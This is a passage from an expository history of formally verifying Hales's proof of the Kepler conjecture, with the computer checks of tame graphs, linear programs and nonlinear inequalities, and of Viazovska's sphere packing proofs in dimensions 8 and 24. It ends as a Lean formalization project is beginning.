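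The loose way of working also caused trouble when the pieces had to be combined. Flyspeck ended up with three libraries for lists, one of the simplest structures in computing. One belonged to HOL Light, one came from Isabelle with the tame graphs, and one came from Coq, another proof assistant, with proof tools that Solovyev had adapted. The team had to reconcile small differences among the three. The two definitions of a planar graph differed much more. The tame-graph program treated a graph as planar if a certain drawing procedure could produce it, while the hypermap library used the counting rule. Part of the 84-page appendix is about how to connect the two definitions.

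Flyspeck also needed maintenance after it was finished. When Harrison changed how his analysis library handled limits, to bring it closer to other proof assistants, someone had to update the Flyspeck scripts. Hales has written that the project still needs reorganizing before others can easily build on it. His model is the formal proof of the odd order theorem, a major result about finite groups. The material in that proof became a general library. If the Kepler conjecture were formally proved a second time, he would want software to generate the formal text from the written one, so that nobody has to keep the two in agreement by hand.

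## 2003 to 2014: checking the computer calculations of the Kepler proof

The main theorem in HOL Light assumes that the list of tame graphs is complete and that the nonlinear inequalities are true. Its proof also relies on tens of thousands of linear programs. Ordinary software had done all three kinds of calculation in 1998, but its output could not be part of a formal proof.

### Why a program's answer does not count

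A kernel accepts a theorem only when it has derived every step with its own rules. A C++ program that tests an inequality and prints "true" gives the kernel no steps to check. The team could have added the result as an axiom, but the proof would then have been only as reliable as the program, its compiler and the processor.

The 1998 programs used floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so most operations round their results. To keep an interval valid, the program must round its lower end down and its upper end up, which requires switching the processor's rounding mode. Each mode stays in effect until the next switch. Hales and colleagues counted at least 400 switches in the original code and noted that compilers, libraries and even processors often get the rounding rules wrong.

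Sean McLaughlin rewrote most of the code between 2004 and 2008. One program could then run all the calculations, and users could switch to slower but more trustworthy arithmetic. It was still an ordinary program, and Flyspeck's code repository keeps such programs in a separate folder that the formal proof does not need.

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow proved that the program for the tame graphs was correct. For the linear programs and the nonlinear inequalities, the team used unverified software to search for proofs, then checked the results in HOL Light.

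### Tame graphs

The main risk in the 1998 Java program was that a mistake in its rules for dropping unfinished graphs could have discarded a counterexample without anyone noticing.

Bauer and Nipkow rewrote the program in Isabelle as a set of equations, each defining a function in terms of simpler cases. These equations are formulas in Isabelle's logic, so Bauer and Nipkow could prove theorems about them. The main theorem is that the program reaches every tame graph. The whole proof is more than 17,000 lines long.

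The rules for dropping graphs were the most delicate part, because rules strong enough to keep the running time manageable were hard to prove safe. Bauer and Nipkow simplified the Java program's rules until they could prove them safe without making the program too slow. Their version may let through some graphs that are not tame, which only adds cases to rule out.

Isabelle can run the program by translating its equations into the programming language ML, and can then accept the result as a theorem. This is much faster than deriving each step from the rules of logic, but it requires trusting the translation and the ML software as well as Isabelle's kernel. The program went through 23 million graphs and kept 2,771. The 1998 list of 5,128 graphs turned out to be complete, but it contained duplicates and graphs that were not tame.

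When Hales rebuilt the proof around Marchal's cells, the definition of a tame graph changed and the team had to repeat the enumeration. The new enumeration went through about two billion graphs, of which 18,762 remained. After some optimization, the run again took only a few hours.

The formalization also exposed a bug in the part of the Java program that used symmetry to save time. The 1998 calculation had never executed that part, so its output was correct. But the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

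### The theorem that Hales copied by hand

The theorem about tame graphs was proved in Isabelle, and everything else in HOL Light. Isabelle accepts results from translated code, but HOL Light's kernel does not. McLaughlin had written a tool to carry proofs from Isabelle to HOL Light, but nobody had maintained it. So Hales translated the statement of the theorem by hand, along with all the definitions it depends on, and the HOL Light proof takes the theorem as an assumption. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

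The danger is a mistake in one of the definitions. If HOL Light's definition of "tame" were accidentally looser than Isabelle's, it would include graphs that the Isabelle proof did not cover, and the HOL Light proof would assume something nobody had proved. A stricter definition would be safe, because the HOL Light proof separately shows that every counterexample satisfies HOL Light's own definition.

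There is a good argument that a faithful translation is enough. No tame graph has more than 15 points, so the theorem concerns only finitely many graphs. In principle, one could write the theorem as a huge formula in true-or-false variables, which would mean the same in both systems. Both systems also take the list of graphs from the same file. The remaining risk is therefore a copying error rather than a mathematical one.

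In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison made a second translation, partly by machine, but by 2022 nobody had compared it with Hales's. Alexey Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could do the whole enumeration itself in about 3,000 hours, which would make the translation unnecessary.

Hales also regrets keeping the old procedure for drawing planar graphs. To connect it to the rest of the proof, he had to verify code that had been translated from Java through ML and Isabelle into HOL Light. He concludes that one should never verify code that was not written with verification in mind.

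### Linear programs

For each tame graph, the conditions on a possible counterexample become linear when a separate variable replaces each angle or other nonlinear quantity. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with the conditions $x + x^2 \le 3$ and $x \ge 2$. Replacing $x^2$ with $y$ gives $x + y \le 3$ and $x \ge 2$. Adding $y \ge 4$, which holds because $x \ge 2$, makes this a linear system with no solution. The argument needs no other fact about squares. In the Kepler proof, many such facts come from the nonlinear inequalities.

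Software for linear programs is fast, but it rounds. Fortunately, it can also supply a certificate, which is a list of multipliers that makes the contradiction easy to check. Another of their examples has the conditions $x - \sqrt2\,y \le \pi$, $x + y \le \sqrt{35}$, $x \ge 5$ and $y \ge 0$. The first step is to replace the irrational numbers with slightly looser decimals:

$$x - 1.42\,y \le 3.15, \qquad x + y \le 6, \qquad x \ge 5.$$

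Adding 1.42 times the second inequality to the first eliminates $y$ and leaves $2.42\,x \le 11.67$. But $x \ge 5$ means $2.42\,x \ge 12.1$, so there is no solution. Anyone can check this arithmetic without knowing how the software found the multipliers. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, a paper on a related theorem, makes the same point about commercial packages such as CPLEX.

Steven Obua first used this method in Isabelle, where he ruled out 2,565 of the 2,771 graphs. The other 206 needed conditions that his version did not yet include. Solovyev then built a new tool in HOL Light for the longer list of graphs. About half of them needed more than one linear program, so a search program split those problems into cases, giving 43,078 linear programs in all.

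The multipliers from the outside software were slightly inaccurate, so the variables did not cancel exactly. Another program corrected the multipliers and scaled them up to whole numbers. HOL Light then only had to multiply and add. Checking all the linear programs took about 15 hours on one computer.

### Proving an inequality with intervals

The nonlinear inequalities were the hardest calculation, as the team had expected from the start. Solovyev and Hales count 985 of them in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* (2013). They usually have six or fewer variables, each with a fixed range, so the possible values form a box. One of the simpler inequalities is that six lengths between 2 and 2.52 always form a tetrahedron with positive volume.

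A computer cannot try every point in a box, but it can calculate with whole intervals. Suppose the claim is that $x(1-x) < 0.3$ for all $x$ between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25, at $x = 1/2$. If $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$, then $1-x$ lies between $1-b$ and $1-a$, so the product is at most $b(1-a)$. On the whole interval this bound is 1, which proves nothing. The remedy is to cut the interval in half and to keep halving any piece whose bound is still too high. For the left half, this goes as follows:

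| Piece | Bound $b(1-a)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1/2]$ | 0.5 | halve |
| $[0, 1/4]$ | 0.25 | proved |
| $[1/4, 1/2]$ | 0.375 | halve |
| $[1/4, 3/8]$ | 0.281 | proved |
| $[3/8, 1/2]$ | 0.3125 | halve |
| $[3/8, 7/16]$ | 0.273 | proved |
| $[7/16, 1/2]$ | 0.281 | proved |

The right half is a mirror image, so eight pieces are enough. They shrink towards $x = 1/2$, where the inequality is tightest.

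The bounds are poor because interval arithmetic treats $x$ and $1-x$ as unrelated, so on $[0,1]$ it allows both to equal 1 at once. This dependency problem gets much worse with more variables. If the range of each of six variables had to be split into eight pieces, there would be $8^6 = 262{,}144$ boxes.

### Taylor bounds and other shortcuts

A better bound uses the slope of the function. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a piece, $w$ half its width, and $M$ the largest size of the second derivative on the piece. Taylor's theorem then gives

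$$f(x) \le f(m) + |f'(m)|\,w + \tfrac12 M w^2.$$

For $f(x) = x(1-x)$, the first derivative is $1-2x$ and the second is $-2$. On $[1/4, 1/2]$, the bound is $0.234 + 0.031 + 0.016 = 0.281$, compared with 0.375 from plain intervals, so this piece needs no further halving. Four pieces are enough for the whole proof.

Checking the sign of the slope works even better, because two pieces are then enough. The function never decreases on $[0,1/2]$ and never increases on $[1/2,1]$, so its largest value on both pieces is 0.25, at $x = 1/2$. In a box with six variables, a slope that keeps the same sign eliminates one of the variables.

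To save time, the search program can skip a point if a neighbouring piece will cover it. In this example, checking either half reduces to checking the point $1/2$, so if the program skipped that point in both halves, it would prove nothing. Solovyev and Hales avoid this by using the shortcut for a decreasing function only if its slope is strictly negative throughout the piece.

A few of the inequalities become equalities at one corner of their box. Halving the box repeatedly would never prove these, because the bound near that corner would always overshoot slightly. The tool instead calculates the exact value at the corner and uses the signs of the slopes to prove the inequality close to it. It applies the usual method to the rest of the box.

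Roland Zumkeller had developed a different method in the proof assistant Coq. It replaces the function with a slightly larger polynomial and rewrites the polynomial in a form whose largest coefficient is an upper bound. This works well for polynomials, but Solovyev and Hales found it weak for functions such as the arctangent when there are many variables. According to Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), the team ended up using HOL Light to redo both the kind of work Zumkeller had done in Coq and the work on linear programs done in Isabelle. So part of Flyspeck's eleven and a half years went into versions that the final proof does not use.

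### From 10 hours to 5,000

Solovyev's tool works in two stages. An ordinary program first determines how to divide each box and which shortcut to use on each piece. HOL Light then follows these instructions and proves every step. The second stage is so slow because HOL Light derives even the sum of two numbers as a theorem from the rules of logic, without using the processor's floating-point arithmetic.

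After Hales spent months reworking the inequalities, the ordinary program could check them all in about 10 hours. The formal check took about 5,000 CPU hours, roughly 500 times as long. This factor is approximate because the two calculations ran on different machines.

In earlier tests on some simple inequalities, the formal check was 2,000 to 4,000 times slower than the ordinary program. For one inequality about an angle of a tetrahedron, the ordinary program took eight seconds and the formal tool nearly five hours. Solovyev and Hales estimated that the full check would take more than four years on one computer, though their rough figures, a 3,000-fold slowdown of a 10-hour calculation, give closer to three and a half years. The final run was faster, probably partly because it used compiled versions of HOL Light.

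Even 5,000 hours was possible only because Solovyev had optimized the arithmetic:

- HOL Light normally stores numbers in base 2, and he used a much larger base. One million has 20 digits in base 2 but only 3 in base 200, so multiplying two such numbers by the school method takes 9 small products instead of 400.
- He had HOL Light prove large addition and multiplication tables in advance, so that it could look up each small sum or product.
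- The ordinary program worked out the smallest number of digits that would suffice for each piece.
- The tool stored intermediate results for reuse and tried plain intervals before the more expensive Taylor bounds.

Hales thinks further optimization might make it possible to check the whole proof on a single laptop. The tool spends most of its time on small boxes where a function is almost zero, like the pieces next to $x = 1/2$ in the example. It also recalculates its bounds on the second derivatives every time it splits a box, which the 1998 programs avoided.

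The formal check ran in July and August 2014 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Flyspeck's completion announcement gives the elapsed time as about 156 hours on 32 cores. One core would have needed about seven months. So the project's largest calculation took less than a week, while people spent far longer developing the methods and writing the tool, which Adams puts at 25,000 lines of code.

Mathematicians still combine a fast search with a slow check. *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (2026) is about convex shapes that can cover every curve of length 1. Its search programs may use floating-point arithmetic, and Lean's kernel then checks the results in about five hours.

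### How people audited the result

The team had divided the inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones and spread them over about 600 separate sessions of HOL Light. A theorem normally cannot pass from one session to another, so the team built a special version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint matches. The fingerprint covers the theorem and every definition, type and axiom behind it. The team then combined all the pieces into one theorem and confirmed that none was missing. An auditor has to examine the special version too, because it accepts theorems from other sessions without checking their proofs.

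A second run of the inequalities at Radboud University in October 2014 gave identical results. It took about 9,370 processor hours, nearly twice the first run's 5,000, so the processing time depends a good deal on the hardware. According to Hales, at least three groups have checked every part of the proof: the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Urban co-wrote the official account, so the referee's check is the most independent of the three.

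Repeating a run does not reveal a flaw in the proof assistant. HOL Light's kernel is small and well studied, but in 2016 Adams described several ways to get around it. In one, a user could overwrite the stored name of a constant and turn the theorem "true" into the theorem "false" in a few lines. He also altered a Flyspeck script so that HOL Light accepted a false formula, and challenged readers to find the trick. Adams argues that an auditor should assume bad intent, especially because Flyspeck paid outside contributors a cash bounty for each lemma they proved.

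Adams recorded the basic logical steps of the written part of the proof and replayed them in HOL Zero, a proof assistant he had designed mainly for checking other systems' proofs. It protects against the overwriting trick and displays formulas unambiguously. Including HOL Light's own libraries, the written part has about 1.3 billion steps. HOL Zero replayed them in about six hours and arrived at the same theorem without any added axioms. Adams then only had to read that theorem and the definitions behind it, instead of hundreds of thousands of lines of script.

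The audit did not cover the three calculations or the hand translation from Isabelle. Adams also points out that it was not independent, because he had worked on Flyspeck.

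## 2016: Viazovska's proofs in dimensions 8 and 24

On 14 March 2016 Maryna Viazovska, a Ukrainian postdoctoral researcher in Berlin, posted a proof that no packing of equal balls in eight dimensions is denser than the one based on the $E_8$ lattice. A week later Henry Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Stephen Miller, Danylo Radchenko and Viazovska posted a proof for the Leech lattice in 24 dimensions. The highest possible densities are therefore

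$$\Delta_8 = \frac{\pi^4}{384} \approx 0.2537, \qquad \Delta_{24} = \frac{\pi^{12}}{12!} \approx 0.00193.$$

Until then, mathematicians had known the highest density only in one, two and three dimensions. The new proofs depend on special properties of the two lattices, so they do not cover dimensions 4 to 7. *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation* (2024) still lists 8 and 24 as the only solved cases above three dimensions.

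### The two lattices

A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of a set of basis vectors, so it looks the same from each of its points.

*The work of Maryna Viazovska* explains why the coordinates of a point in $E_8$ are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, with an even sum. In any dimension $d$, the points whose coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum form a kind of checkerboard. In three dimensions, this gives the face-centred cubic packing. Neighbouring points are $\sqrt2$ apart, and the point with all coordinates equal to $1/2$ lies at distance $\sqrt{d/4}$ from the nearest of them. In three dimensions this distance is only 0.87, which leaves no room for another ball. It grows with the dimension and is exactly $\sqrt2$ when $d = 8$, so a second copy of the checkerboard, shifted by $1/2$ in every coordinate, fits exactly into the holes of the first.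 The two copies together form $E_8$.

Each ball in this packing touches 240 others. The distances between centres are exactly the square roots of the positive even numbers, $\sqrt2, \sqrt4, \sqrt6$ and so on. There is one centre per unit of volume, so the density is the volume of one ball of radius $\sqrt2/2$, which is $\pi^4/384$.

The Leech lattice is more complicated. Like de Laat and Vallentin (2016), in *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*, one can build it from the Golay code, a set of 4,096 strings of 24 zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least eight places. A point belongs to the Leech lattice if it is $1/\sqrt8$ times a list of 24 whole numbers that meets two conditions:

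- The numbers are all even and add up to a multiple of 8, or they are all odd and add up to 4 more than a multiple of 8.
- For each possible remainder on division by 4, write 1 in the places where the number leaves that remainder and 0 elsewhere. The resulting string always belongs to the Golay code.

For example, two 4s and 22 zeros give a point at distance $\sqrt{32/8} = 2$ from the origin. The squared distances between lattice points are again even numbers, but the distance $\sqrt2$ does not occur, so no two points are closer than 2. There is again one centre per unit of volume, so the density is the volume of a 24-dimensional ball of radius 1. Each ball touches 196,560 others.

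The density of 0.2% is low because packing densities fall quickly as the dimension grows. But in the table of record packings up to dimension 36 in Cohn's *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing* (2016), the density rises only once, from dimension 23 to 24.

### An upper bound from a single function

Hales had bounded the density by cutting space into cells. In eight dimensions there are far too many possible cell shapes, and too many ways for them to meet, for anyone to have made this work. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a bound that needs no cells at all. It uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function $f$ into waves. The transform $\hat f(y)$ measures how much of the wave with frequency $y$ the function contains:

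$$\hat f(y) = \int_{\mathbb R^n} f(x)\,e^{-2\pi i\, x\cdot y}\,dx.$$

Let $f$ be a smooth real function on $n$-dimensional space that dies away quickly, as do all its derivatives. Suppose there is a distance $r$ such that

1. $f(0) = \hat f(0) = 1$,
2. $f(x) \le 0$ whenever $|x| \ge r$, and
3. $\hat f(y) \ge 0$ for every $y$.

Then no packing in $n$ dimensions has a density above the volume of a ball of radius $r/2$.

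For packings whose centres form a lattice, the proof takes only a few lines. Let $\Lambda$ be the lattice and $V$ the volume of space per centre. The Poisson summation formula, a standard result of Fourier analysis, states that

$$\sum_{x\in\Lambda} f(x) = \frac1V \sum_{y\in\Lambda^*} \hat f(y).$$

Here $\Lambda^*$ is the dual lattice, which consists of the points whose scalar product with every point of $\Lambda$ is a whole number. (The $E_8$ and Leech lattices are their own duals.) Scale the packing so that the closest centres are $r$ apart. Every term on the left except $f(0)$ is then zero or negative, by condition 2, and every term on the right is zero or positive, by condition 3. Keeping only the terms at the origin gives

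$$1 = f(0) \;\ge\; \sum_{x\in\Lambda} f(x) \;=\; \frac1V\sum_{y\in\Lambda^*}\hat f(y) \;\ge\; \frac{\hat f(0)}{V} = \frac1V.$$

So $V \ge 1$, which means there is at most one ball per unit of volume and the density is at most the volume of one ball. A slightly longer argument covers packings that repeat a finite cluster of balls, and such packings can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible density.

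The theorem turns any suitable function into a bound, but it doesn't provide a way to choose the function. In *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, Cohn and Elkies searched for functions by computer and improved the known bounds in every dimension from 4 to 36. Their bound was too high by only 0.0001% in dimension 8 and 0.07% in dimension 24, compared with about 1% and 27% for the best earlier bounds.

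In three dimensions, the best functions that computers have found give an upper bound of about 0.7797 on the packing density. This is no better than the bound from 1958 and well above the true maximum of 0.7405, so the method does not seem to offer a short proof of the Kepler conjecture.

### Why the magic functions were hard to find

The bound matches the density of $E_8$ exactly only if all the terms that the proof drops, those away from the origin, are zero. Cohn calls a function with this property "magic", and he and Elkies conjectured that magic functions exist in dimensions 8 and 24.

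One can assume that $f(x)$ depends only on the distance $|x|$, since averaging $f$ over all rotations preserves the three conditions. For $E_8$, both $f$ and $\hat f$ must vanish at the distances $\sqrt2, \sqrt4, \sqrt6, \dots$. They must touch zero there without changing sign, except at $\sqrt2$, where $f$ goes from positive to negative.

In one dimension, where the "balls" are intervals that fill the line, Cohn and Elkies could write such a function down:

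$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1-x^2}\left(\frac{\sin \pi x}{\pi x}\right)^2.$$

The squared sine touches zero at every integer, but the denominator cancels the zero at 0. The factor $1/(1-x^2)$ makes the function cross zero at $1$ and $-1$ instead of just touching it. Cohn and Elkies looked for similar formulas in higher dimensions, but those with the right roots were too unwieldy to work with.

It is easy to give either $f$ or its Fourier transform $\hat f$ the right roots, but very hard to do both at once. The obstacle is the same as in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since controlling a function more tightly makes its transform harder to control.

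Computers could approximate the magic functions extremely well. Cohn and Kumar used a polynomial of degree 803, with 3,000-digit coefficients, to show that no packing in 24 dimensions is denser than the Leech lattice by more than a factor of $1 + 1.65\cdot10^{-30}$. Cohn and Miller noticed that the 8-dimensional function seemed to begin $1 - \frac{27}{10}|x|^2$, with an exact fraction that nobody could explain. But these calculations couldn't rule out a tiny discrepancy in later digits. The values $r^2 = 2$ in dimension 8 and $r^2 = 4$ in dimension 24 suggest $r^2 = 3$ in dimension 16, but the computed value there is about 3.025.

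Hales said of the missing function, "I felt that it would take a Ramanujan to find it". Cohn at first worried that someone else would find an easy solution. Later he worried that he would die without seeing one.

### Modular forms

Viazovska built her function from modular forms. A modular form is a function $\varphi(z)$, defined for complex numbers $z$ with positive imaginary part, that has two strict symmetries:

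$$\varphi(z+1) = \varphi(z), \qquad \varphi(-1/z) = z^k\varphi(z).$$

The whole number $k$ is the modular form's weight. The function must also be differentiable in the complex sense and stay bounded as the imaginary part of $z$ grows. These conditions are so restrictive that every modular form of a given weight is a combination of a few basic ones, and knowing a handful of its values is often enough to identify it.

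An important example is the Eisenstein series $E_4$, which has weight 4. With $q = e^{2\pi i z}$, it begins

$$E_4(z) = 1 + 240q + 2160q^2 + 6720q^3 + \cdots.$$

The coefficients count the points of the $E_8$ lattice: 240 at distance $\sqrt2$ from the origin, 2,160 at distance 2, and 6,720 at distance $\sqrt6$. (The lattice and the series have similar names by coincidence.) Because of such links between lattices and modular forms, number theorists had long suspected that modular forms would produce the magic functions, but did not know how.

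The Gaussian, or bell curve, $e^{\pi i z|x|^2}$ is a natural link between modular forms and Fourier transforms. In eight dimensions its Fourier transform is $z^{-4}e^{\pi i(-1/z)|y|^2}$, another Gaussian with $-1/z$ in place of $z$. The second symmetry of a modular form makes the same substitution. If one adds up Gaussians with different $z$, weighted by a modular form, the symmetry therefore determines the Fourier transform of the sum. Cohn had tried this years earlier and given up because he could not control the roots.

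### How Viazovska built the function

Viazovska split the function into two parts,

$$f_+ = \frac{f+\hat f}{2}, \qquad f_- = \frac{f-\hat f}{2}.$$

The Fourier transform leaves $f_+$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $f_-$. Both are therefore eigenfunctions, meaning functions that the transform only multiplies by a number. Since $f$ and $\hat f$ vanish at the same distances, so do $f_+$ and $f_-$. The task is then to find two eigenfunctions with the right roots, without having to control a function and its transform separately.

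She put the roots in by force. With $r = |x|$, both of her eigenfunctions have the form

$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi r^2}{2}\right)\int_0^\infty h(t)\,e^{-\pi r^2 t}\,dt.$$

The squared sine touches zero at $\sqrt2, \sqrt4, \sqrt6$ and so on, much as in the one-dimensional example. It vanishes too strongly at $\sqrt2$, where $f$ has to cross zero, and at 0, where $f$ has to equal 1. The integral makes up for this by becoming infinite at those two distances. If $h(t)$ contains the term $e^{2\pi t}$, for instance, the integral contains

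$$\int_0^\infty e^{2\pi t}e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt = \frac{1}{\pi(r^2-2)},$$

which cancels one of the two roots at $\sqrt2$.

The sine factor spoils the simple behaviour of the Gaussians under the Fourier transform, and getting around this is the heart of the paper. Viazovska wrote the factor as exponentials:

$$-4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi r^2}{2}\right) = e^{\pi i r^2} - 2 + e^{-\pi i r^2}.$$

Multiplying the Gaussian $e^{\pi i r^2z}$ by these three terms shifts $z$ by $1$, $0$ and $-1$. An integral along one vertical line in the complex plane thus becomes three integrals along parallel lines, which start at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The value of such an integral does not change when one bends its path, as long as the function stays well behaved, so Viazovska rerouted all three paths through the point $i$. For the eigenfunction that changes sign, which *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* calls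 $b$, this gives

$$\begin{aligned} b(x) ={}& \int_{-1}^{i}\psi_T(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz + \int_{1}^{i}\psi_T(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz \\ &- 2\int_0^i\psi_I(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz - 2\int_i^{i\infty}\psi_S(z)\,e^{\pi i r^2z}dz. \end{aligned}$$

Here $\psi_I$ is a modular form of weight $-2$ in a looser sense, since it has fewer symmetries and may grow. The usual substitutions give the other two functions, $\psi_T(z) = \psi_I(z+1)$ and $\psi_S(z) = z^2\psi_I(-1/z)$.

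The Fourier transform replaces $z$ with $-1/z$, which fixes $i$, swaps $-1$ with $1$, and swaps $0$ with infinity. The first two integrals therefore swap, and so do the last two. The symmetries of the three functions add a minus sign each time, so $\hat b = -b$. The formula with these four integrals also works at every distance $r$, whereas the formula with the sine converges only for $r > \sqrt2$. The paper gives only the endpoints of the paths, so the people who later formalized the proof in Lean had to choose the paths.

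The other eigenfunction, $a$, needs something new, because ordinary modular forms do not provide a solution. Viazovska used the series $E_2$, which just misses being a modular form:

$$E_2(-1/z) = z^2E_2(z) - \frac{6iz}{\pi}.$$

Combinations of $E_2$ with modular forms are called quasimodular. The one in the proof is

$$\phi_0 = \frac{(E_2E_4-E_6)^2}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{E_4^3-E_6^2}{1728},$$

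where $E_6$ is the Eisenstein series of weight 6. Because $E_2$ occurs in it up to its square, the function $z^2\phi_0(-1/z)$ equals $z^2\phi_0(z)$ plus a multiple of $z$ and a term without $z$, where the multipliers do not change under $z \mapsto z+1$. The three shifted integrals combine the values at $z+1$, $z$ and $z-1$ with weights $1$, $-2$ and $1$. Since

$$(z+1)^2 - 2z^2 + (z-1)^2 = 2, \qquad (z+1) - 2z + (z-1) = 0,$$

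the unwanted terms cancel and only $2\phi_0(z)$ remains. The same swap of paths then shows that $\hat a = a$.

The magic function in eight dimensions is

$$g(x) = \frac{\pi i}{8640}\,a(x) + \frac{i}{240\pi}\,b(x).$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ are purely imaginary, so $g$ is real. The constants make $g(0)$ and $\hat g(0)$ equal to 1 and ensure that $\hat g$ touches zero at $\sqrt2$ without crossing it.

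### The two remaining inequalities

This construction puts roots in the right places, but $g$ or $\hat g$ might still change sign somewhere else. To rule this out, Viazovska went back to the formula with the sine. For $r > \sqrt2$,

$$g(x) = \frac{\pi}{2160}\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi r^2}{2}\right)\int_0^\infty A(t)\,e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt,$$

and $\hat g$ has the same formula with $B(t)$ in place of $A(t)$, this time for every $r > 0$. The two functions are

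$$A(t) = -t^2\phi_0(i/t) - \frac{36}{\pi^2}\psi_I(it), \qquad B(t) = -t^2\phi_0(i/t) + \frac{36}{\pi^2}\psi_I(it).$$

The squared sine and the exponential are never negative, so it is enough to prove that $A(t) < 0$ and $B(t) > 0$ for all $t > 0$. The inequality for $A$ is easier because $\phi_0$ and $\psi_I$ are never negative at these points. The inequality for $B$ requires showing that the second term of $B(t)$ is always larger in absolute value than the first.

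Viazovska treated $t \le 1$ and $t \ge 1$ separately. In each range she kept the first few terms of the series for $A$ and $B$ and proved that the rest was too small to change the sign. She checked these estimates with interval arithmetic, as Hales and Ferguson had done, but she had only two inequalities in one variable, while they had about a thousand, many in six variables. Cohn wrote in 2016 that nobody knew a simple proof of Viazovska's inequalities, though Seewoo Lee has since found a more algebraic one.

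The proof also shows that no other periodic packing is as dense as $E_8$. In any periodic packing of the same density, every distance between centres must be a root of $g$, so its square is an even number. Cohn and Elkies had already shown that such a packing must be $E_8$. In three dimensions, however, infinitely many packings reach the maximum density, which is one reason the Kepler conjecture is hard to prove.

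### What changes in 24 dimensions

The second proof follows the same plan with different functions.

| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | $E_8$ | Leech |
| Distance at which $f$ crosses zero | $\sqrt2$ | $2$ |
| Weight of the quasimodular form | $0$ | $-8$ |
| Weight of the modular form | $-2$ | $-10$ |
| Inequalities to prove | 2 | 3 |
| Method of checking them | interval arithmetic | exact fractions |
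| Pages in the *Annals of Mathematics* | 25 | 17 |

The new quasimodular form is much less tidy than $\phi_0$:

$$\varphi = \frac{25E_4^4 - 49E_6^2E_4 + 48E_6E_4^2E_2 + (25E_6^2-49E_4^3)E_2^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Miller described the search in an interview that de Laat and Vallentin printed with their article. The team read Viazovska's paper on a Tuesday morning. By Wednesday they knew what properties the new functions needed, and on Thursday they had a program to search for such functions. When multiplied by $\Delta^2$, the candidates for $\varphi$ are combinations of five known functions. The team matched them against the numbers that Cohn and Miller had computed, and found one eigenfunction on Thursday night and the other on Friday morning. Graphs showed that the inequalities held, but the team still had no rigorous proof.

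That proof needs an extra step. The squared sine vanishes at $\sqrt2$, but the Leech lattice has no two points at that distance, and the magic function and its transform both equal $1/156$ there. The integral must therefore diverge fast enough at $\sqrt2$ to cancel the root completely. As a result, the formula for $\hat f$ works only for $r > \sqrt2$, and proving that $B(t)$ is never negative doesn't show that $\hat f$ is nonnegative at shorter distances.

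To cover them, Cohn and colleagues separated out the two fastest-growing terms of $B(t)$ for $t \ge 1$. They calculated what these terms contribute to the integral and found a formula that is positive for $r < \sqrt2$, because $3\pi$ is less than 10. For the rest they needed a third inequality:

$$B(t) > \left(\frac{t}{39} - \frac{10}{117\pi}\right)e^{2\pi t} \quad\text{for all } t \ge 1.$$

All three proofs work the same way. The team multiplied each expression by $\Delta^2$, which keeps the coefficients of its series from growing too fast. They cut the series off at $q^{50}$ and showed that the missing terms add up to at most $10^{-50}q^6$. They then replaced $\pi$ with fractions slightly above or below it and bounded the factors of $t$, which left a polynomial with rational coefficients. Sturm's theorem, which counts a polynomial's real roots, shows that this polynomial has none in the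 relevant range, so its sign doesn't change there.

The computer does this in exact arithmetic, so there are no rounding errors to control. The team published its code for the free program PARI/GP and noted that other algebra software could easily repeat the calculations. It also helped that the two sides of these inequalities are never equal, unlike those of some Kepler inequalities.

### How the proofs differ from Hales's

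The two papers total 42 pages in the *Annals*, about a third the length of Hales's abridged proof in the same journal.

Mathematicians accepted the new proofs quickly. Cohn said that several people understood Viazovska's argument within days, and the number theorist Peter Sarnak called her paper "stunningly simple, as all great things are." The 24-dimensional proof was a good test of the argument, because the team had to rework every step for other functions. Both papers appeared in the *Annals* in 2017, about a year after they were posted, compared with seven years for Hales's proof.

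Computers mattered more to the discovery than to the finished proofs. Without the numerical work, few people would have believed that the magic functions existed, and the team also used that work to find the function for dimension 24. Readers can follow nearly all of the argument on paper, which they can't do with Hales's proof, and need a computer only for the last few inequalities.

Formalizing the papers takes more work than their length suggests, however, because anyone who does it also has to prove the results they cite or find a way to avoid them. Viazovska took the Cohn–Elkies bound from the 2003 paper and the basic theory of modular forms from textbooks. Her error estimates also required bounds on how fast the coefficients of her series can grow. To prove, for instance, that the $n$-th coefficient of $\phi_0$ is at most $2e^{4\pi\sqrt n}$, she cited convergent formulas from the research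 literature.

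## 2024 to January 2026: people formalize much of the 8-dimensional proof in Lean

In March 2024 Maryna Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalize her 8-dimensional proof in Lean. By the end of January 2026 they and their collaborators had written nearly all the definitions and much of the theory of modular forms, but had not yet proved several important steps in Lean.

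### How the project began

The maintainers tell the project's history in *The Sphere Packing Project*, a post on the Lean community's blog. On 29 November 2023 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave a lecture at EPFL, the university in Lausanne where Viazovska is a professor. Hariharan was there on exchange from Imperial College London, and Buzzard introduced him to Viazovska at the reception. Hariharan wanted to learn the proof from her by formalizing it.

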